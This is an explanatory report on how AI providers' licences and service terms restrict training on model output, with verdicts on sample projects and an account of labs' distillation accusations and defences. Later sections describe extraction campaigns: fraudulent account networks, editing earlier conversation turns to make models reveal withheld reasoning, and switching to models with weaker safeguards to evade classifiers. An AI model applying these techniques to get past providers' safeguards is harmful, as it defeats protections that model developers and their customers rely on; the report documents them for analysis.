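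| DeepSeek-R1 | Expressly allowed |
| Kimi K2 | Allowed; very large products may have to display the Kimi name |
| Qwen3 | Allowed |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Allowed |

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that permitted most commercial use but prohibited using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A company could sell a chatbot that ran on Llama 2 and could probably train a small email classifier on its answers, but couldn't use those answers to improve a language model from Mistral. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 in April 2024.

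Meta dropped the ban three months later with Llama 3.1. Since then, developers have been able to train any kind of model on Llama's output, but if they release the model rather than keep it to themselves, its name must begin with "Llama". This matters very little to a university. It could deter a company trying to build its own brand almost as much as a ban would, because the company would have to name its main product after a competitor's model.

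Microsoft's terms for Meta's Llama models on Foundry require customers to display "Built with Llama" if they use a model or a derivative in a product, and the terms count distilled models as derivatives. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use Llama. Very few companies are that large, and several are Meta's main rivals, so the threshold lets Meta exclude some competitors without mentioning competition.

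Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma don't ban competing models. A model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly to Gemma counts as a "model derivative" under the terms, though the output itself doesn't. A developer who publishes such a model must pass on Google's restrictions on harmful uses and include a copy of the terms.

Whether a model counts as a derivative depends partly on the developer's aim. A small chatbot trained to imitate 50,000 of Gemma's answers is a derivative, even if it contains none of Gemma's parameters. If a developer instead uses Gemma's labels to train a program that sorts reviews as happy or angry, the program probably isn't a derivative, because it doesn't perform like Gemma. Many cases are less clear, such as a chatbot trained on answers from several models, with 5% from Gemma. Google avoided this problem with Gemma 4 by releasing it in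 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rule about output.

### Grok 2, gpt-oss and the Chinese models

An open-weight licence can be nearly as strict as an API contract. xAI's Grok 2 licence forbids using the model or its output to "train, create, or improve" foundation models, large language models or general-purpose models, except for permitted modifications of xAI's own models. The ban doesn't cover a narrow classifier, so the insurer could train one on answers from a downloaded copy of Grok 2, but it would need permission to train it on answers from SpaceXSI's API.

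The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) applies the same Grok 2 licence to the content of Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopedia, although some of that content may also be available under a Creative Commons licence. A lab that copied the encyclopedia into its pretraining data could therefore face a complaint from SpaceXSI even if it had never sent Grok a prompt.

OpenAI is much more permissive with its open-weight models. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell the models. The main conditions are that anyone who distributes copies must include the licence and mark the files they changed. A rival lab may run gpt-oss on its own machines and train a competing chatbot on the answers, but OpenAI forbids doing this with answers from its API. This limits what OpenAI gives up, because it offers its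 most capable models through the API and doesn't release their weights.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, another short open-source licence, and stated on the model's page that people may distil it to train other language models. The MIT licence doesn't mention output, so the statement mostly removes doubt about whether distillation is allowed. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, originally came with a custom licence that treated some distilled models as derivatives, much as Gemma's terms do.

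Alibaba's licences for Qwen changed in much the same way as Meta's. Its 2023 licence banned using the model's output to improve other large language models. A September 2024 licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model allowed this, but required anyone who released the resulting model to write "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition.

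Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The licence adds a condition that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface. The condition also covers products that use derivative works of the model, so it would clearly apply to a large company that fine-tuned K2 and put the result in its app. It applies less clearly to a different model trained only on K2's answers because Moonshot, unlike Google with Gemma, doesn't define derivative works to include distilled models.

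### The same model through an API

A company's service terms, not the licence for its model's weights, govern what customers may do with answers from its API, even if the API runs the same model. When DeepSeek released R1, it also changed its service terms to let API customers use the output for distillation, so at that point both the licence and the terms allowed it. Developers who use Moonshot's or Alibaba's API can't rely on the Kimi or Qwen licence for this and have to follow the company's service terms.

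Developers who find those terms too strict can run the weights themselves or pay another company to host them, in which case the host's terms also apply. Claude and GPT models lack this advantage because their makers control all authorised access to them.

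## Five common projects judged under each provider's terms

The table below applies the business contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI to five common projects. It assumes that the chat models are general assistants, that the coding assistant runs on a different company's model, and that nobody has negotiated special permission. "Unclear" means that the customer and the provider could each make a reasonable case.

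| Project | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gemini API | Google Cloud | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university trains a chat model on the answers and releases the weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A company trains a private classifier on the answers to sort support tickets | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An engineer has the hosted model write training code for an open-weight chat model | Forbidden | Unclear, probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
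| A developer has the hosted model grade a chat model's answers during training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A start-up uses the hosted model to build a rival coding assistant and trains no model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### The university's chat model

The group sends a hosted model tens of thousands of prompts, fine-tunes a downloaded model on the answers and publishes the result. This repeats the Alpaca project with a newer teacher model, and every provider forbids it. Anthropic bans using Claude "to train competing AI models", and its help article lists general-purpose chatbots among the prohibited uses. OpenAI and Google also ban competing models. SpaceXSI bans training any large language model on Grok's output, even one that doesn't compete.

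The group would have a weak argument against OpenAI if it said that a university competes with no one because it sells nothing. OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't cover customers who sell or distribute them, and OpenAI would have had little reason to mention distribution if it thought that free models couldn't compete. Against Google, the group could add that a file of weights isn't a service like the Gemini API. But developers could run the file instead of paying Google, and another company could host it and sell access.

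Permission would change the verdict, and Anthropic can give it in writing, while OpenAI and SpaceXSI can give it in an order form. Google's API terms don't mention any way to get approval. Keeping the weights private would help with OpenAI and the Gemini API, because a model that outsiders can't use doesn't take customers away. It would help much less with Anthropic and SpaceXSI, which also restrict training models that don't compete.

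Releasing the weights is also hard to undo. Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers 30 days to fix a serious breach before ending the contract over it. A company can delete a private model in that time, but a university can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

### The private ticket sorter

The company uses a hosted model to label 50,000 old tickets as billing, delivery or returns, then trains a small classifier on the labels. OpenAI's exception for private classifiers covers this. But giving an outside call centre a copy of the classifier would count as distributing it, so the company should run the classifier itself and send the call centre only the sorted tickets.

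The company can use the Gemini API without an exception from Google, because a ticket sorter doesn't compete with the API. But it should use the paid tier, because support tickets contain names and addresses. Outside Europe, Google uses content from the free tier to improve its products and tells customers not to submit personal information to that tier. On Google Cloud, the sorter would replace a Google model, so building it would break the contract unless the company used Google's own tuning tools.

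Anthropic's position is the least clear. Its ban on competing models doesn't cover a ticket sorter, but its usage policy requires prior authorization to train any model on Claude's output. Anthropic's help article allows "Content categorization systems", and the company building the sorter could argue that the article is the authorization. Anthropic's commercial terms give this argument some support, because they require communications under the contract to be in writing but let Anthropic make electronic ones by posting them on its website.

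The article's ban on using outputs as "training targets" weakens the argument, but the permission to build categorization systems would mean little if the labels couldn't be used as training data. Getting confirmation from Anthropic by email would still be safer than relying on this argument.

SpaceXSI forbids customers to train "other artificial intelligence systems" on Grok's output unless an order form permits it. It uses the same phrase in its promise not to train on customers' content. If a ticket sorter were too simple to count as an AI system, the customer could train one on Grok's output, but SpaceXSI could also train its own ticket sorters on the customer's tickets.

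### The engineer's training code

In this project, all the training data is licensed text, and the hosted model only writes or debugs the program that trains the chat model. Anthropic and Google restrict the use of the service, so the engineer breaks their terms by using Claude or the Gemini API to help build a competitor. OpenAI restricts only the use of output, but the program is output and probably counts as used to develop the chat model.

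SpaceXSI's enterprise terms ban using output "to train" a model, which might cover only its use as training data. Its acceptable use policy also bans using the service or its output "to develop" competing models, which clearly includes writing their code.

These verdicts would be the same whether or not the engineer's employer publishes the weights, but they could change with the model's purpose. If the model predicts floods, OpenAI and the Gemini API allow the work. Anthropic most likely does too, although its usage policy, read literally, would require authorization, because running a training script that Claude wrote is using an output to train a model. Anthropic's examples of unauthorized training are scraping and distillation, which both concern training data. It also sells Claude as a programming tool, so it can hardly want customers to request authorization for every training script.

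Shared tools are harder to judge. Suppose the engineer maintains a free library that thousands of people use to load training data, and has Claude fix a bug in it. Some of those people are building chatbots, and Anthropic forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor. The clause doesn't require the customer to know about the attempt. But "support" more naturally means helping a particular project, so the engineer is probably safe unless a rival lab asked for the fix. She has even less to worry about under OpenAI's terms, because a library isn't a model.

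### Grading another model's answers

Developers often improve a chat model by generating several answers to the same prompt and using a stronger model to score them. Training then makes the chat model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The stronger model may influence the chat model only through these scores, with none of its text used in training.

A score such as 7 out of 10 counts as output under OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's terms. OpenAI defines output as whatever its services return based on the customer's input, and SpaceXSI defines it as any response or result, so using scores to train a competing chat model breaks both contracts. Anthropic and Google don't need to prove that a score is output, because the developer has used their services to build a competitor.

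Some developers train a separate reward model to imitate the hosted model's scores, then use that model for the rest of the grading. OpenAI's exception for classifiers arguably covers a private reward model, but not the chat model it helps train.

The answer changes if grading comes after training. A developer who finishes a chat model and then has GPT grade it for a published comparison hasn't used the grades to develop anything. If the developer uses them to choose which version to release or what to fix in the next model, the ban applies. A single evaluation of a finished model should also be safe under Anthropic's commercial terms, since they forbid using Claude *to build* a competitor.

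OpenAI and the Gemini API also allow grading during training if the model being trained doesn't compete. Anthropic's help article doesn't settle whether Anthropic allows this. The model learns to earn high grades rather than reproduce them, so a grade isn't a training target in the usual sense, but Anthropic's usage policy still requires authorization to train a model on outputs.

### The rival coding assistant

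The OpenAI and Gemini API terms allow the start-up's project because they ban only competing models. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, bans building "a competing product or service". Google Cloud bans similar and competing products.

SpaceXSI bans products that compete with it "directly or indirectly". Its consumer terms list running code as something Grok may do for a user, so a coding assistant competes with Grok at least indirectly.

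If the start-up's assistant runs on Claude, the verdict is less clear, because Anthropic also lets customers use Claude to run their own products. SpaceXSI's terms conflict in the same way. Its enterprise customers may connect Grok to their own products and offer those products to users, but they must also follow the policy that bans competing products.

The start-up's coding assistant also collects a history of which suggestions programmers accept, and this is useful training data. But if the assistant runs on GPT, the start-up would be using output to develop a rival to Codex if it trained its own code-writing model on the accepted suggestions. OpenAI's exception would still let it train a small classifier that decides when to show a suggestion, as long as the classifier runs on the start-up's servers and isn't part of the software that users install.

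### What "compete" means

None of the four companies defines "compete", and much of the table depends on what the word means. If the university, the engineer and the developer doing the grading were all working on a model that turns buoy readings into weather bulletins for fishing boats, and none of the four companies sold anything similar, ten of the twelve verdicts on their projects would change. That count excludes Google Cloud.

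OpenAI and the Gemini API would allow all three. Anthropic would most likely allow the training code, but it would become unclear whether it allows training on Claude's bulletins or grades, as it is for the ticket sorter. SpaceXSI would still forbid training on Grok's bulletins or grades. It is unclear whether it would allow the training code, because its policy may ban developing all machine learning models or only those that compete.

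The companies' terms also differ in what a model may not compete with. Google's API terms ban models that compete "with the Services", and give the Gemini API and AI Studio as examples of those services. A developer could therefore use the API to train a model that ranks results for a small search engine, because the model would compete with Google Search but not with the API. OpenAI's ban covers models that compete with any of its products and services, and SpaceXSI's covers anything that competes with the company.

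Anthropic's commercial terms don't specify what a competing product has to compete with. The most natural reading is that it has to compete with the services the contract covers, but in its help article, Anthropic compares customers' models with its own models.

Even a weak model may count as a competitor, because Anthropic seems to judge competition by the kind of work a model does and not by whether it takes customers. Its help article prohibits "Models designed for open-ended text generation", whatever their quality. That would apparently include a tiny model that a student trains on Claude's answers to write four-sentence stories for toddlers. In ordinary business usage, products compete for customers, and hardly anyone would cancel a Claude subscription for this one. Developers can apply Anthropic's test more easily, because they know what they are building before they know how well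 it will turn out. But the test also rules out projects that do Anthropic no commercial harm.

A product can also become a competitor when the provider enters its field. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to write a travel-booking agent, and Anthropic later launches one. The start-up didn't break the ban by writing the first version, because Anthropic had no competing product then. Using Claude to write the next version would be much harder to defend. Anthropic promises not to apply changes to its terms retroactively, but launching a product doesn't change the terms. The contract also has no grace period for customers in this position.

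### Where Anthropic is stricter

Anthropic is stricter about the coding assistant than OpenAI and the Gemini API, but no stricter than Google Cloud or SpaceXSI. This difference probably affects more customers than any other in the table, since far more companies write software than train chat models. Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about private classifiers, but less strict than SpaceXSI, which forbids them without a negotiated exception. Anthropic's terms on training a general chat model are similar to the others'.

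Deliberately breaking Anthropic's commercial terms could also cost a customer less than breaking OpenAI's or SpaceXSI's, because those companies lift their limits on damages for wilful misconduct and Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic could therefore claim no lost profits, and at most a year's fees for its other losses, unless the law overrides those limits.

The ranking by strictness is different for people who use the apps. Google's app terms are the strictest of the four on the ticket sorter, because its general terms ban using AI-generated content to develop machine learning models, whether or not those models compete. ConductAtlas summarises this as a ban on training "third-party" models, but Google's wording has no such limit. A ChatGPT subscriber doesn't get the exception for classifiers, but can train a ticket sorter that doesn't compete with OpenAI, as long as nobody uses a script to collect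 the labels.

### Guidance for researchers and what they have done

None of these contracts has an exception for academic or non-commercial research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness. The comparison is now partly out of date, because Google's current API terms took effect in March 2026 and SpaceXSI's enterprise terms date from October. A research group that collects answers over a year may have to check the terms several times.

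Anthropic's help article is the most detailed official guidance, but it doesn't mention universities or publication. It prohibits "Reverse engineering training methods", which could affect even researchers who don't train any models. For example, the ban might cover a group that sends Claude thousands of prompts to work out what feedback Anthropic used in training. But because the article is about training models with Claude's output, Anthropic more likely means people who want to copy its methods.

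SpaceXSI lets official red teams, and others with its written consent, circumvent Grok's safeguards, but its policy has no similar exception for researchers who want to train a model. Its enterprise terms also treat "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential. A group that used Grok to grade students' essays through a business account, then published how often its grades matched the teachers', could therefore be in breach even if it never trained a model.

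Researchers have handled the restrictions in different ways. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic use, citing OpenAI's terms as one reason. The developers of Vicuna, another 2023 chatbot, trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website, and described its demo as non-commercial and subject to OpenAI's terms. Databricks, an American software company, trained its first Dolly model on Stanford's data. For the second, in April 2023, its employees wrote about 15,000 instructions and answers so that businesses could use the model commercially.

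Limiting a finished model to research doesn't undo a breach, because OpenAI's ban applies when a customer develops the model. The limit does support an argument that the model isn't meant to compete. Databricks' approach of having thousands of employees write the data is the safest of the three, but few university groups have that many people.

Some researchers still openly distil closed models. The 2025 paper on black-box on-policy distillation used a version of GPT-5 as the teacher for an open-weight Qwen model. But it came from Microsoft, which has its own agreements with OpenAI, so a university can't treat it as a precedent. If the research doesn't depend on a particular closed model, a university group can download DeepSeek-R1 and train on its answers, which DeepSeek explicitly allows.

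## What the labs report about distillation and how they enforce the ban

DeepSeek lets anyone train on R1's answers, but OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of building R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. American labs and government agencies have since accused seven other Chinese companies of similar conduct. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusing labs, which can see their customers' traffic and publish totals from it but not the logs.

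### The accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but gave no details. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also accused DeepSeek of distillation that month.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 together with the reviewers' questions. The company said that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. This denial doesn't rule out distillation from the final answers of OpenAI's models, which customers could see even though OpenAI hid the full reasoning at the time.

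OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on February 12, 2026. In the memo, as quoted by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs through "new, obfuscated methods". According to a policy brief from the think tank FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI alleged that the extraction had continued over the past year, which would mean that countermeasures hadn't stopped it.

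The same day, Google published a report on attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. Mahmood, in written testimony to the same committee in April, went further than Google by citing the report as an accusation against Chinese companies, and Wildeford describes it similarly.

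Anthropic gave much more detailed counts on February 23. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and data attached to the requests, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior employees. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It says that when it launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Even DeepSeek's total, the smallest of the three, was about three times the number of examples Stanford used to train Alpaca.

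In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, Lawfare reported. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven labs and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
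|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which lab used Claude most heavily. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

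The two sets of figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach a total of 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day after June 5, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it. That average is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that Alibaba's use more than tripled after Anthropic had identified the campaign.

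Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over another ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

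The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from outside vendors and included them in its training data. The contractual ban applies more clearly to such vendors than to a company that only buys their transcripts.

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a September 8 advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies dated DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, before R1's release. This supports OpenAI's original suspicion, though perhaps not independently, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and OpenAI may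 do the same.

On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and declined to say more "for security reasons".

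### The replies and what outsiders can check

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed covered the February accusations, none of the three labs had responded publicly. Alibaba didn't answer a June request for comment from *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

In the newspaper article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects that the labs used fake accounts and had no permission. Tian's point doesn't address that complaint. He also may not have been a neutral observer, since Anthropic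 accused SenseTime three months later.

In June, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and criticised Anthropic's hidden safeguard, wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic's claims were "not transparent enough with the facts" to be fully believable, and that the company hadn't explained why it couldn't prevent the behaviour. He also distinguished between extracting hidden reasoning and paying for ordinary answers. If the Chinese labs were only paying for ordinary answers, he had little sympathy for American labs seeking government action against them, even though the terms forbid the practice.

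Anthropic's September report partly meets this objection by describing what each lab did with the exchanges, including extracting reasoning. But readers still can't check whether a particular account belonged to Alibaba. Anthropic has good reasons to keep its logs private, because they contain customers' data and would reveal how it detects abuse. An outside auditor could examine them without causing either problem.

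The accusations are probably broadly right, since several companies report similar campaigns and Anthropic could compare MiniMax's traffic with its public product plans. The exact counts, and which lab was behind each group of accounts, are less certain.

OpenAI also defines the offence more broadly than Anthropic does. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's output or reasoning to help train or improve another model. A university that openly trained a chat model on 50,000 answers from either company's model would break that company's terms, but only OpenAI's definition would put the university in the same category as Moonshot.

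### How much a student gains

A small amount of good data can considerably improve a student model on a narrow task. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult questions, many in mathematics, and collected the reasoning and answers that Google's Gemini wrote for each. At the time, Google showed that reasoning to customers. The researchers then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model solved 8 before the training and 15 after it.

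The researchers had picked the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000. Training on 1,000 random questions from the pool gave a score of 11, and training on the whole pool gave 16. The selected questions gave 15, and on a 30-question test a one-point difference isn't meaningful, so they worked about as well as 59 times as many questions. This is one reason to be wary of judging the Chinese labs' campaigns by the number of exchanges.

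In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, a common alternative that rewards a model for correct answers. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the same competition, the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 47.0% and the distilled model 72.6%, while R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning, which customers of a closed model usually can't.

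Anthropic has measured how much that restriction lowers a student model's performance. It trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both scored below Opus 4.8 itself, which scores 88.6% according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*.

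The experiment measures how much full reasoning adds to summaries. Measuring how much distillation adds would also require the student's score before training. A student that had already scored 70% would have learned almost nothing from the summaries, while one that had scored 40% would have learned a lot.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern when it trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students given exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries.

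Training on final answers alone can also be enough for some purposes. In the 2025 paper on black-box on-policy distillation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GPT-5's chat answers performed comparably to its teacher on everyday prompts, as judged by another model. But as with Alpaca, this kind of test may reward a student for sounding like its teacher.

All of these student models started from models whose makers had already paid for their general training. No public experiment shows how much of a commercial model such as Qwen 3.7 came from Claude. EconoTimes points out that the accusers' figures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Just Security cites a Brookings view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American ones with far less computing power. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science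 adviser, warned in an April memo about products that seem comparable only on selected benchmarks.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell a lab's own work from what it copied. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic had warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic also says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing it. But the main teacher was another American lab's model, with Claude Opus 4.6 mostly grading the answers, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos. If GLM-5.3 does rival Mythos at hacking, either the other lab's model was about as capable as Mythos or Zhipu contributed a lot itself.

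Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic or the American agencies accused. Zhang's decision suggests that a well-informed executive expected distillation to help, but it doesn't show how much.

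Anthropic also reports that, in its own experiments, distilling a frontier model could help a student model gain biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. This happened because the student became better at reasoning in general. A safeguard that only blocks dangerous questions can't prevent this, so Anthropic has a safety reason to try to detect distillation itself.

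### Account bans and regional checks

Anthropic has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. But a well-organised group can replace its accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can remove them together.

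Regional rules make some of these bans easier to justify. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that uses Claude breaks the rules whatever it uses Claude for. Anthropic can close the account without showing that anyone trained a model. The rule also excludes Chinese organizations that don't build models, such as hospitals, and it doesn't restrict U.S. competitors.

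Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity if it sees signs that they are reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. The tighter checks also burden honest academics. OpenAI says it improved its own sign-up controls and network monitoring after the July campaign.

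Labs can enforce the ban much more easily against customers who use their own name. On August 1, 2025, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated the terms by using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. According to *WIRED*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI said that evaluating competitors' models was standard in the industry and that it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

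Both companies could be right, since OpenAI could have used Claude for comparisons, which the terms probably allow, and also for help with building GPT-5, which the terms forbid. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Its public complaint didn't mention distillation.

### Withheld reasoning

Because full reasoning is useful for training a student model, labs increasingly keep it from customers. Anthropic now returns a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, because attackers used such edits to get Claude to output it. OpenAI made a similar change. If a developer edits an earlier message, its API discards the reasoning that followed.

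Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed distillers collecting around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quoted the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower", an equivalent reduction. OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

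These are large improvements, but neither figure measures how much worse the resulting student models are. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's figure as a drop in suspected extraction, so it would overstate the real drop if an attacker found a method Anthropic couldn't detect.

Lambert suspected in June that the labs hadn't stopped distillation because reasoning models have a deep tendency to reveal their reasoning, and fully preventing this would make them much less intelligent. OpenAI's 0.2% result suggests that a lab can come close to preventing it, at least against the attacks it tested, without giving up on a more capable model. Lambert's guess that protection would weaken the labs' economic position was more accurate. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens from paying distillers.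 Lambert put Fable 5's price at twice that of Opus, which works out at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus. At those prices, each trillion tokens would have brought in between $5 million and $25 million before discounts.

Hiding a model's full reasoning also hurts customers who aren't distilling anything. O'Shei, a developer, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because they are often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. A user who can read an agent's plan to delete a database has a chance to stop it. A summary may be enough, but the customer has to trust the lab's software to include the important part. Some developers have also had to rewrite their software to work with Anthropic's new restrictions.

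### Classifiers

Distillation is hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the campaign OpenAI described, the 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious prompts each over two days, so the evidence was the pattern across accounts.

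Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier to recognise individually, and Anthropic has built a two-stage classifier to block them. It says fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests trigger the classifier. A company sending 10,000 harmless requests a day could therefore expect fewer than ten to be blocked, assuming its requests were typical.

Even a rate that low can produce many mistakes if attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in every thousand is an extraction attempt and that the classifier catches all of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 1,000 attempts and could also block up to 999 innocent requests, nearly half of the total blocked. These mistakes matter because since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by its most accurate classifiers. It also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying.

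Attackers can respond by going to another lab. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defences.

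### Copying a model and using it as an engineer

The labs often discuss two different activities together: copying a model's abilities from its answers, and using the model to help engineer a competing one.

Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models and also had Claude help build its internal development systems and research new model designs. This engineering help could have improved Qwen even if Alibaba had never trained on Claude's output. SenseTime combined distillation and engineering help more closely by using Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

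The clauses and safeguards cover these activities unevenly.

| Clause or safeguard | Copying through answers | Engineering help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial ban on building competitors | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's usage policy on training with outputs | Covered, for any model | Covered only on a literal reading |
| OpenAI's ban on using output to develop competing models | Covered | Probably covered if the lab uses the code |
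| Google's ban for the Gemini API | Covered | Covered |
| Withheld reasoning | Made less effective | Not affected |
| Distillation classifiers | Blocked if detected | Not targeted |
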